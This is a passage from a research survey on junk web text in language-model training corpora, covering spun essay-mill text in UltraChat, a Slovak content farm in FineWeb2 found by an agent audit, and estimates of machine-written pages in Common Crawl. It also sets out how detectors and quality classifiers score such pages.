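The clearest trace of spun essay advertising in model training comes from UltraChat, a public collection of about 1.5 million conversations for teaching a base model to behave like an assistant. Wadhwa, Zhao and colleagues (2024) used summarising tasks from UltraChat to study how models correct their own mistakes, and printed two of the tasks in an appendix to *Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback*. One contains a long, garbled text about Ultius, a company that sells essays, followed by a request to summarise Ultius's prices and compare them with other companies'.

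The text looks like the work of a spinner. It contains the phrases "recorded historical past", presumably once "recorded history", and "the comfort of house". (The Best Spinner's dictionary offered "house" as a replacement for "home".) One sentence begins "College students and college students", probably because the program replaced two different words for students with the same term. The company's name appears in the middle of unrelated sentences, and one passage is mostly a string of essay titles. The text resembles the "essay farms" that Bahri and colleagues found among the worst pages of their sample. Nothing in it shows that Ultius wrote or paid for it, and parts of it are unflattering, with complaints about high prices and imperfect grammar.

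The way UltraChat was built explains how the text got there. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations*, generated the conversations with two copies of ChatGPT, one of which played the user. A third of the conversations open with a request about an existing text. For these, the researchers took 100,000 texts from C4 and had ChatGPT write five requests about each. They joined each text and request with fixed templates, one of which starts with "Given the text:", as the Ultius example does.

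The text ends with a posting date of 30 March 2019, which also fits, since C4 comes from the April 2019 crawl. The text therefore passed C4's filters, as the stitched-together text of a Slovak content farm later passed those of another corpus. According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, C4's language filter kept only pages that a program rated at least 99% likely to be English. Such a test does little to remove spun text, which still consists of English words, even when they are strangely combined.

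UltraChat may even contain proportionally more essay-service text than C4. Ding and colleagues wanted 20 kinds of writing, including personal essays and product reviews, and found them by searching each page's web address for keywords. If "essay" was one of the keywords, the search would have collected pages from essay mills along with genuine essays. This is a guess, because the paper does not list the keywords.

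What a model learns from such an example depends on the stage of training. A model pretrained on C4 would learn to predict the garbled words. In UltraChat, the text is part of the user's message, and Ding and colleagues trained their own model only on the assistant's replies, so it had the garbled text as context but was not trained to produce it. The model could still learn some of the text's content, because the replies would restate it in fluent English.

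Wadhwa and colleagues' appendix includes an example of such a restatement, though it was written by Meta's Llama 2 and is not the reply in UltraChat. Llama 2 listed Ultius's prices in neat tiers and gave two different prices for the same kind of paper from a competitor. It also suggested that Ultius's guarantees could make the company a more attractive choice. The reply gave no sign of how poor the source was. UltraChat's own reply may have been more careful, since Ding and colleagues found that ChatGPT often declined to answer when the simulated user asked for information missing from the text.

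This is a single example, which Wadhwa and colleagues printed for other reasons. It shows that spun text about essay services can pass from a web page through C4 into post-training data, but not how often that happens.

### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

Another odd phrase, "vegetative electron microscopy", is better evidence that a model can absorb nonsense from its training data, though it did not come from spinning. No such technique exists. In Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*, Magazinov, one of the researchers behind the work on tortured phrases, suggested that the phrase came from a faulty scan of a 1959 article. The article was printed in two columns, with "vegetative" directly opposite "electron microscopy", and software may have read straight across. Translation probably contributed too, since the phrase appeared in two Iranian papers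 in 2017 and 2019, and the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, estimated when language models learned the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" by giving several models snippets of the original papers to continue. GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, while the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, released years later, still produced the error.

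The researchers compared what was known about each model's training data and inferred that Common Crawl was the most likely source. They did not report finding the page that GPT-3 learned from. *A View of How Language Models Will Transform Law* (2024) lists four other sources for GPT-3: text related to Reddit posts, two collections of books, and Wikipedia. GPT-3 was also far larger than GPT-2, and larger models memorise more rare text, so size could explain some of the difference between them.

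The case shows that a nonsense phrase can persist through several generations of models even when it is very rare. As of April 2025, Google Scholar found this one in only 22 papers. The case doesn't measure how common spun text is, and spun phrases might not persist as this one did, because training data that contains "counterfeit consciousness" a few times will contain "artificial intelligence" vastly more often. Snoswell and colleagues' test would work on tortured phrases too. A researcher could give a model the opening of a spun sentence and see whether it continues with the tortured phrase or the real term.

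## A content farm inside the Slovak part of FineWeb2

*Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan, 2026) traced 1,408,437 pages in the Slovak part of FineWeb2 to what appears to be a single network of junk sites. These pages make up 5.32% of the Slovak documents and about an eighth of the words, and all of them had passed the corpus's filters.

FineWeb2 is Hugging Face's counterpart to FineWeb for languages other than English. The paper *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) describes how one set of programs turned 96 Common Crawl snapshots, from 2013 to April 2024, into corpora for 1,868 combinations of language and script. The programs set filter thresholds automatically from statistics on each language. The researchers were able to test the results by training models in only 14 languages, not including Slovak. Slovak has about five million speakers, and its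 part of the corpus contains 26,470,482 documents, too many for anyone to read.

### How the audit worked

Šuppa and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 eleven read-only tools for exploring the corpus. The model could count and group pages by web address, crawl date or language score without limit, but it could read no more than 300 documents per run. The researchers told it to look for systematic defects but didn't name any. For each defect, it had to write a rule that selects the affected pages, measure how many pages the rule matches, and record what the rule wrongly matches.

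In the first run, the model had read 162 documents when it recorded the farm. Its rule selects every page on firebaseapp.com or web.app, two domains where Google hosts sites for free. Two more runs independently produced the same rule, at $2.21 to $2.84 per run, and a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, later selected exactly the same pages.

The farm's addresses combine a keyword, usually about money, with random letters. One keyword is "akozbohatnut", Slovak for "how to get rich", and others refer to taxes, job vacancies and buying gold. The pages are made of fragments copied from elsewhere, such as finance glossaries, news items and unrelated questions and answers, and some switch into Czech or Slovenian partway through. One page starts by describing a children's keyring for coins and soon switches to a Czech notice about JavaScript.

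A native Slovak speaker then labelled a sample of the pages each rule selected, mixed with random pages from the corpus. The speaker did not see the web addresses or know which rule had selected a page. A page counted as defective if it was not mainly in Slovak or was junk, such as a string of keywords or incoherent machine-generated text.

### From documents to words

The farm's share of the words follows from its share of the documents and two average lengths:

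share of words = share of documents × (average words per farm page ÷ average words per page in the corpus)

Farm pages average 1,011 words, compared with 438 for the whole corpus, so the farm's 5.32% of pages contain 12.3% of the words (5.32% × 1,011 ÷ 438). The table gives the farm's share in each unit.

| Unit | Farm | Whole corpus | Farm's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts | 2,851 | 351,844 | 0.8% |
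| Documents | 1,408,437 | 26,470,482 | 5.3% |
| Words | 1.4 billion | 11.6 billion | 12.3% |

The farm's share grows at each step because it has more pages per host than other sites (about 494 against 72) and more words per page (1,011 against about 406). A program that joins fragments can make pages of any length. Counting documents can therefore badly understate how much of a model's training text comes from a farm.

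Repeating documents during training can change the farm's share again. Penedo and colleagues recommend using some documents up to ten times, depending on how many near-copies of the document existed before deduplication. In their French data, pages without copies were more likely than average to fail the filters, so those pages get the minimum weight of one. If Slovak follows the same pattern, the reweighted corpus would include each farm page once and many ordinary pages several times, and the farm's share would fall below 12.3%.

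### A farm that came and went

The farm is almost absent from crawls before 2022. It peaks at 38.7% of the documents from a crawl in early 2023 and falls to 0.39% by the last crawl in the corpus. Only 23 of the 96 crawls contain pages that match the rule.

The 38.7% is a share of what remained after filtering. FineWeb2 removes duplicates across all crawls, so an ordinary page that Common Crawl fetched ten times counts towards only one crawl. The farm's share of the pages that Common Crawl fetched in early 2023 was therefore probably lower.

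ChatGPT does not explain the farm's early growth, although the timing is close. The farm's share had already passed 6% in a crawl from about October 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November. The pages also read like pasted fragments rather than the fluent prose of a current language model. The farm's text therefore has more in common with the output of spinning software than with the text on the machine-written sites that have spread since 2022.

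### Why the filters let it through

Each of FineWeb2's filters tests for something that the farm's pages do not get wrong.

- **Language identification.** Slovak pages need a confidence score of at least 0.667. The farm's pages average 0.98, because most of the fragments are real Slovak.
- **Heuristic filters.** One rule requires at least two very common words of the language, which excludes gibberish and menus. Fragments of real sentences contain plenty of them.
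- **Deduplication.** Farm pages almost never have a near-copy, so there was nothing to remove.

The lack of near-copies is likely due to each page combining its fragments differently, so that two pages may share a passage but not enough of their total wording. The random letters in the addresses, which Claude gives in its notes as the reason, can't explain it because deduplication compares the text of pages and not their addresses.

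Stricter filter settings would have raised the farm's share of the documents from 5.3% to about 8.6%. Šuppa and colleagues tried requiring a language score of at least 0.9, no more than one near-copy, and agreement from three other language-identification programs. These settings kept 86.6% of the farm's pages but only 52.0% of all other pages. FineWeb2 does not use a learned quality classifier, so the audit does not show whether one would have caught the farm.

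The farm also had to get past Common Crawl's link ranking, which some evidence suggests keeps junk out. For *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)*, Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues (2025) had people read samples in 22 languages. Pages from Common Crawl's 2017–2020 crawls were about half as likely to look unnatural as pages from older crawls or from the Internet Archive, probably, the researchers think, because Common Crawl switched to harmonic centrality in 2017. Free hosting may have helped the farm get around the ranking. If Common Crawl ranks firebaseapp.com as one domain, a new junk site there starts with a score based on links to thousands of other people's sites. Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens.

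### What the native speaker's labels support

The count of 1,408,437 is exact, but it covers pages on two hosting domains that honest developers also use. The labels give a rough idea of how many of these pages are junk. The table compares the farm with three of the other defects the model reported and with the random pages.

| Pages | Share of documents | Pages labelled | Defect rate | 95% interval |
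|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm on free hosting | 5.32% | 19 | 0.74 | 0.51–0.88 |
| Pornographic spam | 0.39% | 19 | 0.84 | 0.62–0.94 |
| Czech, or Czech mixed with Slovak | 0.17% | 21 | 0.81 | 0.60–0.92 |
| Translated articles on "slo." addresses | 0.28% | 14 | 0.07 | 0.01–0.31 |
| Random pages | – | 25 | 0.08 | 0.02–0.25 |

The intervals for the farm and the random pages do not overlap, so the farm's pages are clearly worse than the rest of the corpus, but 19 labels from one person leave the size of the difference uncertain. Multiplying the count by the interval gives an estimate that defective pages on these two domains make up 2.7% to 4.7% of the corpus. The five pages the speaker accepted could belong to legitimate sites or be farm pages with a readable opening.

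Claude noticed hundreds of unrelated domains, many apparently hijacked, that each had a section beginning with "slo." and published the same articles, mostly about health. The articles' addresses contained Russian words in Latin letters, which suggests machine translation from Russian. The labels did not support this finding, because the speaker judged only one page in 14 defective, about the same rate as for random pages.

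This result reflects how readable the pages are more than who made them. Under the labelling instructions, a decent translation counted as good text. Partway through, the researchers clarified that a fluent page is junk if it exists only to place links or keywords, but 12 of the 14 labels date from before then, and the speaker reviewed and kept them without judging the pages again. Someone who reads one article with its address hidden also can't know that dozens of other sites carry it. If the sites exist to catch search traffic, they are a content farm with competent prose, and checking pages one at a time is a poor way to find such farms. The sites hold 3.22% of the corpus's words, at roughly 5,000 words per page.

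### Simple samples found the farm too

The farm was easy to find without an agent. For comparison, Šuppa and colleagues gave the same model 300 documents at once, with no tools, and asked it to propose defects. They chose the documents in four ways: at random, by lowest language score, by disagreement between language-identification programs, and by number of near-copies. The model found the farm in every sample except the one with the most near-copies. A random 300 documents contain about 16 farm pages on average, so this is unsurprising. From the sample with the lowest language scores, the model proposed four rules that the labels supported, more than in any of the three agent runs. That run cost $1.03.

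The agent contributed measurement, since it could count a rule's matches across the whole corpus and check when they appeared. Rerunning all seven finished rules over the 26.5 million documents takes 0.7 seconds, while having a language model classify the opening of every document would cost at least $12,000. But a rule that lists two hosting domains will miss a new farm that uses a different one.

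The farm shows up 16 times in 300 random pages, so it probably survived because hardly anyone had looked for it. In Hugging Face's *fineweb-c* project, volunteers rated FineWeb2 pages in their own languages and flagged malformed ones, with a target of 1,000 ratings per language. By July 2025, Slovak had 221 ratings from five people, and Hugging Face was no longer actively supporting the project.

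### Are smaller languages more vulnerable?

The same farm would be a negligible share of the English data. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) gives document counts by language for FineWeb and FineWeb2, so we can calculate what share 1.4 million extra farm pages would make up in each language.

| Language | Documents | Share if a farm added 1.4 million |
|---|---|---|
| English | 24 billion | 0.006% |
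| French | 360 million | 0.4% |
| Czech | 66 million | 2% |
| Basque | 1.6 million | 47% |

One operator can therefore distort a small language's corpus in a way that is impossible in English. English may still have at least as much farm text overall, because a language with more readers should attract more farms.

Content farm text can also reach small languages through translation. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (2024) presents evidence that low-quality English pages, probably written for advertising revenue, are machine translated into many smaller languages at once. Because these languages have much less text in total, each translated page makes up a larger share of it than the original does of English.

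Speakers of 23 languages checked random documents for Oepen and colleagues and marked unnatural ones, such as word lists for search engines, pages made mostly of boilerplate, and very obvious machine translation. Smaller languages did not consistently have more of these documents. The 95% interval for the share of unnatural documents was 4–9% for Slovak and 0–5% for English, but it was 10–21% for French and 13–23% for Japanese, both large languages, and 0–1% for Catalan. It was highest for Czech, at 24–30%, but one Czech annotator marked 34% of the documents and another marked 1%, so the differences between languages in this survey may come largely from differences between annotators.

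In *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling*, Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues (2026) used their own crawler to collect websites in South Slavic languages, which are related to Slovak. They checked the 250 largest domains in several of these languages by hand. Domains with mainly machine-generated, machine-translated or badly encoded text held 15% of all documents in the 2024 crawl, up from 1% in 2021 and 2022. The earlier check covered only Slovenian and Croatian, so the two figures may not cover quite the same languages. This kind of check would catch the Slovak farm only if it grouped all the firebaseapp.com addresses together, because each one contributes so few pages.

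Other kinds of spam also appear in training data for widely spoken languages. In *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined GPT-4o's vocabulary, the list of tokens it uses. A string of characters gets its own entry if it is frequent enough in the text used to build the list. Of the entries with more than two Chinese characters, 46.6% were phrases they classed as polluted, mostly from gambling and pornographic sites. This is a share of vocabulary entries, not of text. For mC4, the multilingual version of C4, they estimated that 2–3% of the Chinese text was polluted.

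The smallest languages have different problems. Signoroni and Rychlý (2026), in *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn*, checked corpora of Lombard, a regional language of northern Italy, and found only 7% of their CulturaX sample usable. Nearly all the rest was bot-written Wikipedia stubs about towns and stations. In 70% of FineWeb2's language corpora, more than half the documents come from Bible or Wikipedia sites. Commercial farms may have little reason to write in languages with so few readers. The languages most exposed to them could therefore be mid-sized ones like Slovak, which have enough readers to earn money from but few enough pages for one farm to make up a noticeable share.

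Some of the farm's addresses contain Swedish keywords, such as "investerarpengar" ("invest money"), so the same operation may have published in Swedish too. Šuppa and colleagues ran part of their test suite on eleven other languages in FineWeb2, but left out the rule for the farm, which they had written only for Slovak. An easy next test would be to count the pages on those two domains in the Swedish part of FineWeb2 or in the English FineWeb.

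## Machine-written websites in Common Crawl since 2022

The Slovak farm and the spinning programs needed text that someone else had written. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, anyone has been able to generate an article or a whole website from just a short description. Two studies from 2026 measured how much of this text is in Common Crawl. One classed 20.9% of new sites as mostly machine-written, and the other found signs of AI authorship on 10% of pages.

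### What language models changed for content farms

Demand Media aimed to commission an article only if it would earn more than it cost. If an article on a narrow topic would earn $2 in advertising over its lifetime, a farm that paid a freelancer $10 to write it would lose $8, while a farm that paid a few cents for a language model's output would keep nearly all of the $2. Cheap text therefore makes many more topics profitable to cover. Building the site has become cheap too. *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (He, Govindan and Madhyastha, 2025) reports that the website builder Wix could generate a complete site, with a blog and service pages, in minutes and at no cost.

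Some publishers seem to have responded to ChatGPT by publishing faster. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) studied established sites that appeared in Bing's search results. After ChatGPT's release, the Internet Archive captured new pages from the median site that had become machine-written at 2.3 times the earlier rate. On other sites, the rate fell to 0.7 times its earlier level. One group of 18 related sites, each covering a single narrow keyword such as eggs, holds more than 290,000 posts, about a tenth of what eHow had in early 2012.

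### How DeGenTWeb classifies a website

DeGenTWeb is a program that finds machine-written sites, meaning sites whose informational prose comes mostly from a language model with little human input. It classifies a site in four steps.

1. It keeps English pages with at least 200 tokens of main text. It drops pages that fail a slightly relaxed version of Dolma's heuristic filters, and pages that mostly repeat others on the same site.
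2. It scores 15 of the remaining pages with Binoculars, a free detector. Binoculars measures how surprising the text is to one language model and divides that by how surprising a second model's predictions are to the first. Machine text tends to get a low score.
3. It reduces the 15 scores to nine numbers, the 10th, 20th and so on up to the 90th percentile, which describe how the scores are spread.
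4. A simple classifier takes the nine numbers and labels the site.

Because of the first step, the pages DeGenTWeb evaluates would pass much of the heuristic filtering for a real training corpus.

He and Govindan trained and tested the program on sites whose authorship they knew. The human-written ones were 10,000 sites that Common Crawl archived in October 2014. To make the machine-written ones, they had a language model describe each page of 1,172 of these sites in a few sentences, then write a new page from the description alone. In 30 trials with different halves of the data for training and testing, the program wrongly flagged about 0.12% of the human sites and missed about 1.5% of the machine-written ones. With only one page per site, it missed 15.2%. The false alarms included htmlbible.com, because the Bible appears so often in training data that language models can easily predict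 its text.

The program also rarely flagged sites where a language model had only polished human text, catching at most three of 328 in any trial.

### Why a 1% error rate is too high

Human-written sites are usually the large majority, so false positives can make up a substantial share of a detector's flags even at a rate of 1%. Suppose 50 of 1,000 sites are machine-written, and a detector catches all 50 but also flags 1% of the 950 human-written ones. Then 9.5 of its 59.5 flags, or about one in six, are wrong. The table repeats the calculation for other rates.

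| False positive rate | Wrong flags if 5% of sites are machine-written | Wrong flags if 25% are |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | 2% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 16% | 3% |
| 4.5% | 46% | 12% |

The problem affected DeGenTWeb's 2025 pilot, in which He and colleagues classed 451 of 10,479 Common Crawl sites (4.3%) as machine-written. The pilot also flagged 16 (1.22%) of the 1,315 sites that Common Crawl had fetched only before ChatGPT existed. If that rate held across the whole sample, more than a quarter of the 451 flags were wrong.

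The 4.5% in the last row comes from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which scored 5.1 million Common Crawl pages with a free detector called Open Pangram. The detector was set to flag 1% of the human text in a benchmark, but it flagged 4.5% of English-only web pages from before 2022. These flags were almost certainly errors, since a stronger commercial detector from the same company flagged only two of 20,100 pages from those years. Web pages contain templates and fragments that benchmarks lack, so a detector's advertised error rate may be far below its error rate on a crawl.

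### From 2.0% to 20.9% of new sites

He and Govindan ran the finished program on sites drawn at random from Common Crawl's archives for January 2020 to July 2026. Of about 1.3 million sites, 117,069 had the 15 suitable pages. The program classed 7.3% of these as machine-written.

The more widely quoted figures group the sites by age, using the date of each site's earliest sampled page in place of its founding date. Machine-written sites made up 2.0% of those first archived in the second half of 2022, 25.0% in the first half of 2025 and 20.9% in early 2026. The last figure comes from only 2,839 sites, but random sampling error for a group of that size is about 1.5 percentage points either way, which is unlikely to explain the whole fall from 25.0%.

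He and Govindan suspect that the detector works less well on newer AI-written sites. It detected none of the 67 new sites they generated with Wix's updated builder in September 2026. It also missed every test site made with several 2026 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, so the 20.9% is a lower bound. Pangram's commercial detector identified the new Wix sites, but using it on 100,000 sites would cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars.

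Visokay and colleagues corrected for their detectors' errors and found no slowdown. They estimate that the share of pages with AI-generated or AI-edited text rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year from then until August 2026. They also cite the firm Graphite, which found that the share among newly published English articles was roughly stable from early 2025 to early 2026. The growth of new machine text may have levelled off in some parts of the web, but DeGenTWeb's dip is weak evidence for that.

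Some older sites have changed too. He and Govindan compared 34,172 sites that had enough dated pages from before and after ChatGPT, and on 14.0% of them the later pages looked distinctly more machine-written. When they shuffled the dates at random, only about 1% of sites met the same test.

### In Bing's results

People who search for instructions often find machine-written sites. He and Govindan searched Bing for the titles of 10,000 wikiHow articles between February and August 2025 and classified 18,169 of the sites it returned. They labelled 13.6% of those sites as machine-written, and 43.8% of the searches had at least one such site in the top ten results. Bing ranked these sites almost as high as the others, with a median position of 12, compared with 11 for the others.

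About two thirds of the machine-written sites in the Bing sample had addresses that were already in use, or at least registered and archived, before 2023. Some were abandoned domains with new owners. CGS.org, for example, once belonged to the nonprofit Center for Governmental Studies and later carried generic posts about subjects from weather to tattoos. Buying an old domain could help a farm get into Common Crawl, because other sites' links to the old owner's pages still count towards the domain's harmonic centrality. The study did not test this.

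### Owners and income

Advertising income from sites that share a Google AdSense account goes to the same person or company. Among sites with AdSense accounts, 17.3% of the machine-written ones shared an account with another site in the study, compared with 8.8% of the others. Both figures are lower bounds on common ownership, since an owner can open several accounts and the study covered only a sample of sites. The 18 sites with 290,000 posts share one account, and each credits all its articles to an invented author with an AI-generated portrait.

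Another group of 32 sites, built from identical code, carries no adverts. They link to members of SAPE, a Russian network whose customers pay for links to raise their search rankings.

He and Govindan used a language model to sort about 24,000 sites from both samples by type. The percentages in this table are calculated from their counts.

| Type of site | Share of machine-written sites | Share of other sites |
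|---|---|---|
| Service businesses | 36% | 29% |
| Editorial sites | 29% | 23% |
| Online shops | 14% | 10% |
| Affiliate sites | 10% | 6% |
| Software services | 3% | 3% |
| Personal sites and organisations | 2% | 20% |
| Other | 6% | 8% |

The largest group is businesses such as plumbers and clinics that use a language model to fill their websites. Content farms would mostly be among the editorial and affiliate sites, which together make up 39%. The study has no separate figure for essay mills, which would probably count as service businesses.

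In the Common Crawl sample, 79.6% of machine-written sites had a clear financial incentive to attract visitors, such as adverts, referral links or something to sell, compared with 59.9% of other sites. Across both samples, machine-written sites were more likely to use AdSense (16.9% against 12.1%) and less likely to have subscription or donation links (3.1% against 8.6%). He and Govindan conclude that these sites tend to earn money from single visits instead of building a regular readership, which was also how eHow worked.

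### Pew's count of pages

The Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) counted pages instead of sites. It sampled 10,000 random English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026, 490,000 in all. Open Pangram scored each page from 0 (human) to 1 (machine), and the study counted every page that scored at least 0.2. The count includes pages that a person wrote and an AI system substantially edited. In the July 2026 crawl, 10% of pages reached that score.

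A crawl contains many pages older than ChatGPT. Among pages dated after its release, the machine-written share was 35%. However, according to Pew Research Center's methodology, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date in their code, and these are not a random sample. Pages on news sites and blogs, for example, are probably dated more often than pages on plumbers' websites.

The share also varied by domain. In the first half of 2026 it was 9.4% on .com, 4.6% on .org, 1.0% on .edu (about 16 of 1,571 pages) and 0.8% on .gov. The .edu and .gov figures show little, because Open Pangram flagged about 1% of all pages even before ChatGPT. Visokay and colleagues' corrected estimates are much higher, at about 6% each for .edu and .gov and 29.5% for .com, but the order is similar.

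### Reconciling 20.9% with 10%

The 20.9% is for new sites, while the 10% is for all pages in one crawl, old and new. Each study also reports a figure closer to the other's.

| Study | New and old material | New material only |
|---|---|---|
| He and Govindan, sites | 7.3% (2020 to July 2026) | 20.9% (first archived in early 2026) |
| Bestvater and colleagues, pages | 10% (July 2026) | 35% (dated after ChatGPT's release) |

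Within each column, the page figure is higher, partly because the two measures are defined differently. If a third of a site's pages are machine-written, DeGenTWeb will normally not flag the site, but those pages still count in Pew's sample. Pew also counts AI-edited pages, and its detector is better at recognising them. In *Interpreting Pangram*, a blog post about the company's detector, Ronacher (2026) notes that people who use a language model as a writing assistant often find their posts labelled 100% AI.

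Counting sites rather than pages could make the figures higher or lower. DeGenTWeb counts the 18 sites with 290,000 posts as 18 sites, while a random sample of pages includes them in proportion to how many of their pages are in the crawl. The Slovak farm similarly looked small when counted by host.

Eligibility rules matter even more. Visokay and colleagues used Common Crawl and Open Pangram, as Pew did, but estimated that 24% of all pages and 32.8% of English-only pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, a month after Pew's last crawl. They counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, which are 58% of the pages that Common Crawl fetches. Pew mentions no minimum length in its methodology. Visokay and colleagues also corrected for machine text that the detector misses. In tests on fully machine-written English text, the detector caught about 72.5%.

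A rough calculation with these two numbers closes much of the gap. If none of the short pages in Pew's sample were flagged, the flagged share of longer pages would be 10% ÷ 0.58, or 17%. Dividing by 0.725 to allow for missed text gives 24%. Visokay and colleagues' figure for all pages at least partly in English works out at about 28%. The two studies used different detector thresholds and text extraction methods, so their figures are unlikely to match exactly.

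The higher estimate is probably the better guide to training data, because corpus makers also discard menus and very short pages. But it is a share of pages, not tokens, and describes the crawl before deduplication and quality classifiers.

Ranking domains by their links offers some protection against AI text. Visokay and colleagues sorted domains by PageRank and found AI text on 11.6% of pages in the best-connected group, which includes the Internet Archive and Harvard, and on 27.5% in the least connected, which includes sites for hair salons and dog walkers. The two least connected groups account for 79% of the growth in AI text since 2021, but they also contain 70.5% of the pages.

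### Machine-written, commercial and bad

These percentages are estimates of machine-written material, not of content farms. A plumber's machine-written page about blocked drains is commercial, but it may be accurate and useful. Some machine-written blogs, such as those He and Govindan found about bird care and gemstones, have no visible source of income. Content farms can also publish articles written by people, as eHow did. The detectors could also miss a farm like the Slovak one, which pasted together human sentences. Adverts and referral links show how a site could make money, but not what its owner intended or whether its articles are any good.

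Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, tested for some effects on quality. They sampled pages by the month when the Internet Archive first captured them, from August 2022 to May 2025, and took the longest paragraph of each page. Pangram's commercial detector classed about 35% of those from mid-2025 as AI-generated or AI-assisted. Pew cites this figure as support for its own 35%, but the two figures describe different populations about a year apart, so the exact match is partly luck.

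To measure accuracy, Dolezal and colleagues extracted factual claims from the pages and had 50 people check them against reliable sources. Months with more AI text did not have significantly more false claims (correlation −0.19, p = 0.27). The test was not very sensitive, because with about three years of monthly samples, only a correlation stronger than roughly 0.33 in either direction would have been significant. It also compared months, and directly comparing machine-written pages with human-written ones would be a better test of whether the machine-written pages are less accurate.

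The study found that pages with AI text were 33% more similar to each other in meaning than other pages were, and that their average score for positive sentiment was about twice as high (0.70 against 0.34). A corpus with more of these pages is therefore likely to be more uniform and more cheerful, even if it contains no more errors.

### Effects on benchmark scores

Hugging Face's 2024 report *FineWeb* describes the earliest large test of whether this text harms models. Researchers trained two small models, each with 1.8 billion parameters, on text from each of 96 Common Crawl snapshots, and compared the 192 models on benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. They also counted how often phrases typical of ChatGPT, such as "delve" and "as a large language model", appeared in each crawl. The phrases became much more frequent in crawls after early 2023, yet models trained on the latest crawls did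 well. Hugging Face concluded that the machine text did not seem to do drastic harm and might even help.

The comparison could not isolate the effect of machine text, because crawls differ in many other ways. Some older crawls produced much better models than others, and the researchers could not explain why. The crawls also contained little machine text by current standards. FineWeb's crawls ended in April 2024, and Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 7% of .com pages contained AI text shortly before then, less than a quarter of the share in August 2026. Hugging Face cautioned that the result might not hold for much larger training runs.

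Later experiments have mostly used synthetic text that researchers generated as training material. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models to compare ordinary web text with rephrased web pages and generated textbooks. Such text has a different purpose from content farm posts, so the results do not carry over to them. *How Much Is an AI Token Worth?* (Russell, Glickenhaus and colleagues, September 2026), which He and Govindan cite, is a closer match. It studies scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's performance to the amount of training data, for AI-generated text found on the open web.

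## How quality classifiers score these pages

The Slovak farm got past fixed rules, such as those on language and repetition. Makers of English corpora often add a quality classifier. The GPT-2 detector that Google researchers reused in 2020 served a similar purpose but mainly caught incoherent text. Newer classifiers give higher scores to pages that resemble good text, such as lessons or helpful answers, and these pages could include fluent sample essays.

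### FineWeb-Edu: imitating a large model's grades

*The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) explains how Hugging Face selected educational pages from FineWeb, its 15-trillion-token English corpus. Grading every page with a large language model would have taken too much computing, so the researchers had one grade a sample and trained a much smaller model to predict its grades.

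1. They drew 460,000 random pages from an early 2024 crawl and had Meta's Llama 3 70B grade each one from 0 to 5 for educational value. Llama 3 added up points for separate criteria, which worked better than picking a grade outright.
2. They trained the small model on 410,000 of these grades.
3. They used the other 50,000 to check its predictions. With a pass mark of 3, it reached an F1 score of 82%, a measure that combines how many of the passes were correct with how many of the right pages passed.
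4. They ran it on all of FineWeb, rounded each score to a whole number and kept the pages with 3 or more. That left 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of the corpus.

The small model first turns a page into a list of numbers that represents its content, so that pages with similar content get similar numbers. A linear formula then turns the list into a grade:

grade = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

The x values describe the page, and training sets the constant b and the weights w. The calculation doesn't check whether statements on the page are true. The 82% measures agreement with Llama 3, not with teachers.

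Two details of the method help simple explanatory text pass. The researchers told Llama 3 to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge so that it would not favour highly technical pages such as research abstracts. Rounding also lets any score above 2.5 pass, which is how the achieve.org page got in with a score of about 2.7.

### DCLM: resemblance to question-and-answer text

DCLM (DataComp for Language Models) is a research project that compares ways of filtering Common Crawl. Its classifier learned to separate ordinary web text from question-and-answer text. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) describes the question-and-answer text as mostly conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4. The rest came from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple words.

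The classifier uses fastText, a very fast program that scores a text by its words and pairs of neighbouring words. In effect, it learns a weight for each word or pair, averages the weights over the page, and converts the average into a probability. The pair "this means" might have a positive weight and "order now" a negative one.

When a classifier averages word weights, a long essay can outweigh the short advertising around it. Suppose, for illustration, that a page has a 1,000-word sample essay with an average weight of +0.5 and 200 words of sales text with an average of −1. The page's average is (1,000 × 0.5 − 200 × 1) ÷ 1,200 = +0.25, which is still positive.

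The classifier ignores word order beyond neighbouring pairs, so it probably can't detect an article that contradicts itself. It should also favour pages that read like GPT-4's answers, which could include many of the machine-written sites that have appeared since 2022. Nobody seems to have tested that on content farms.

### From keeping pages to repeating them

A more recent method sorts pages into quality tiers, rather than only accepting or rejecting them, and repeats the better tiers more often in training. The Allen Institute for AI used it for its open model Olmo 3, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the AI company Reflection applied it. After deduplication, Reflection had 47 trillion tokens of general English web text, which heuristic filters cut to 14.9 trillion. A classifier then sorted the text into twenty tiers. Reflection kept the top nine and used that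 text about 1.5 times on average, and the best tiers about twice.

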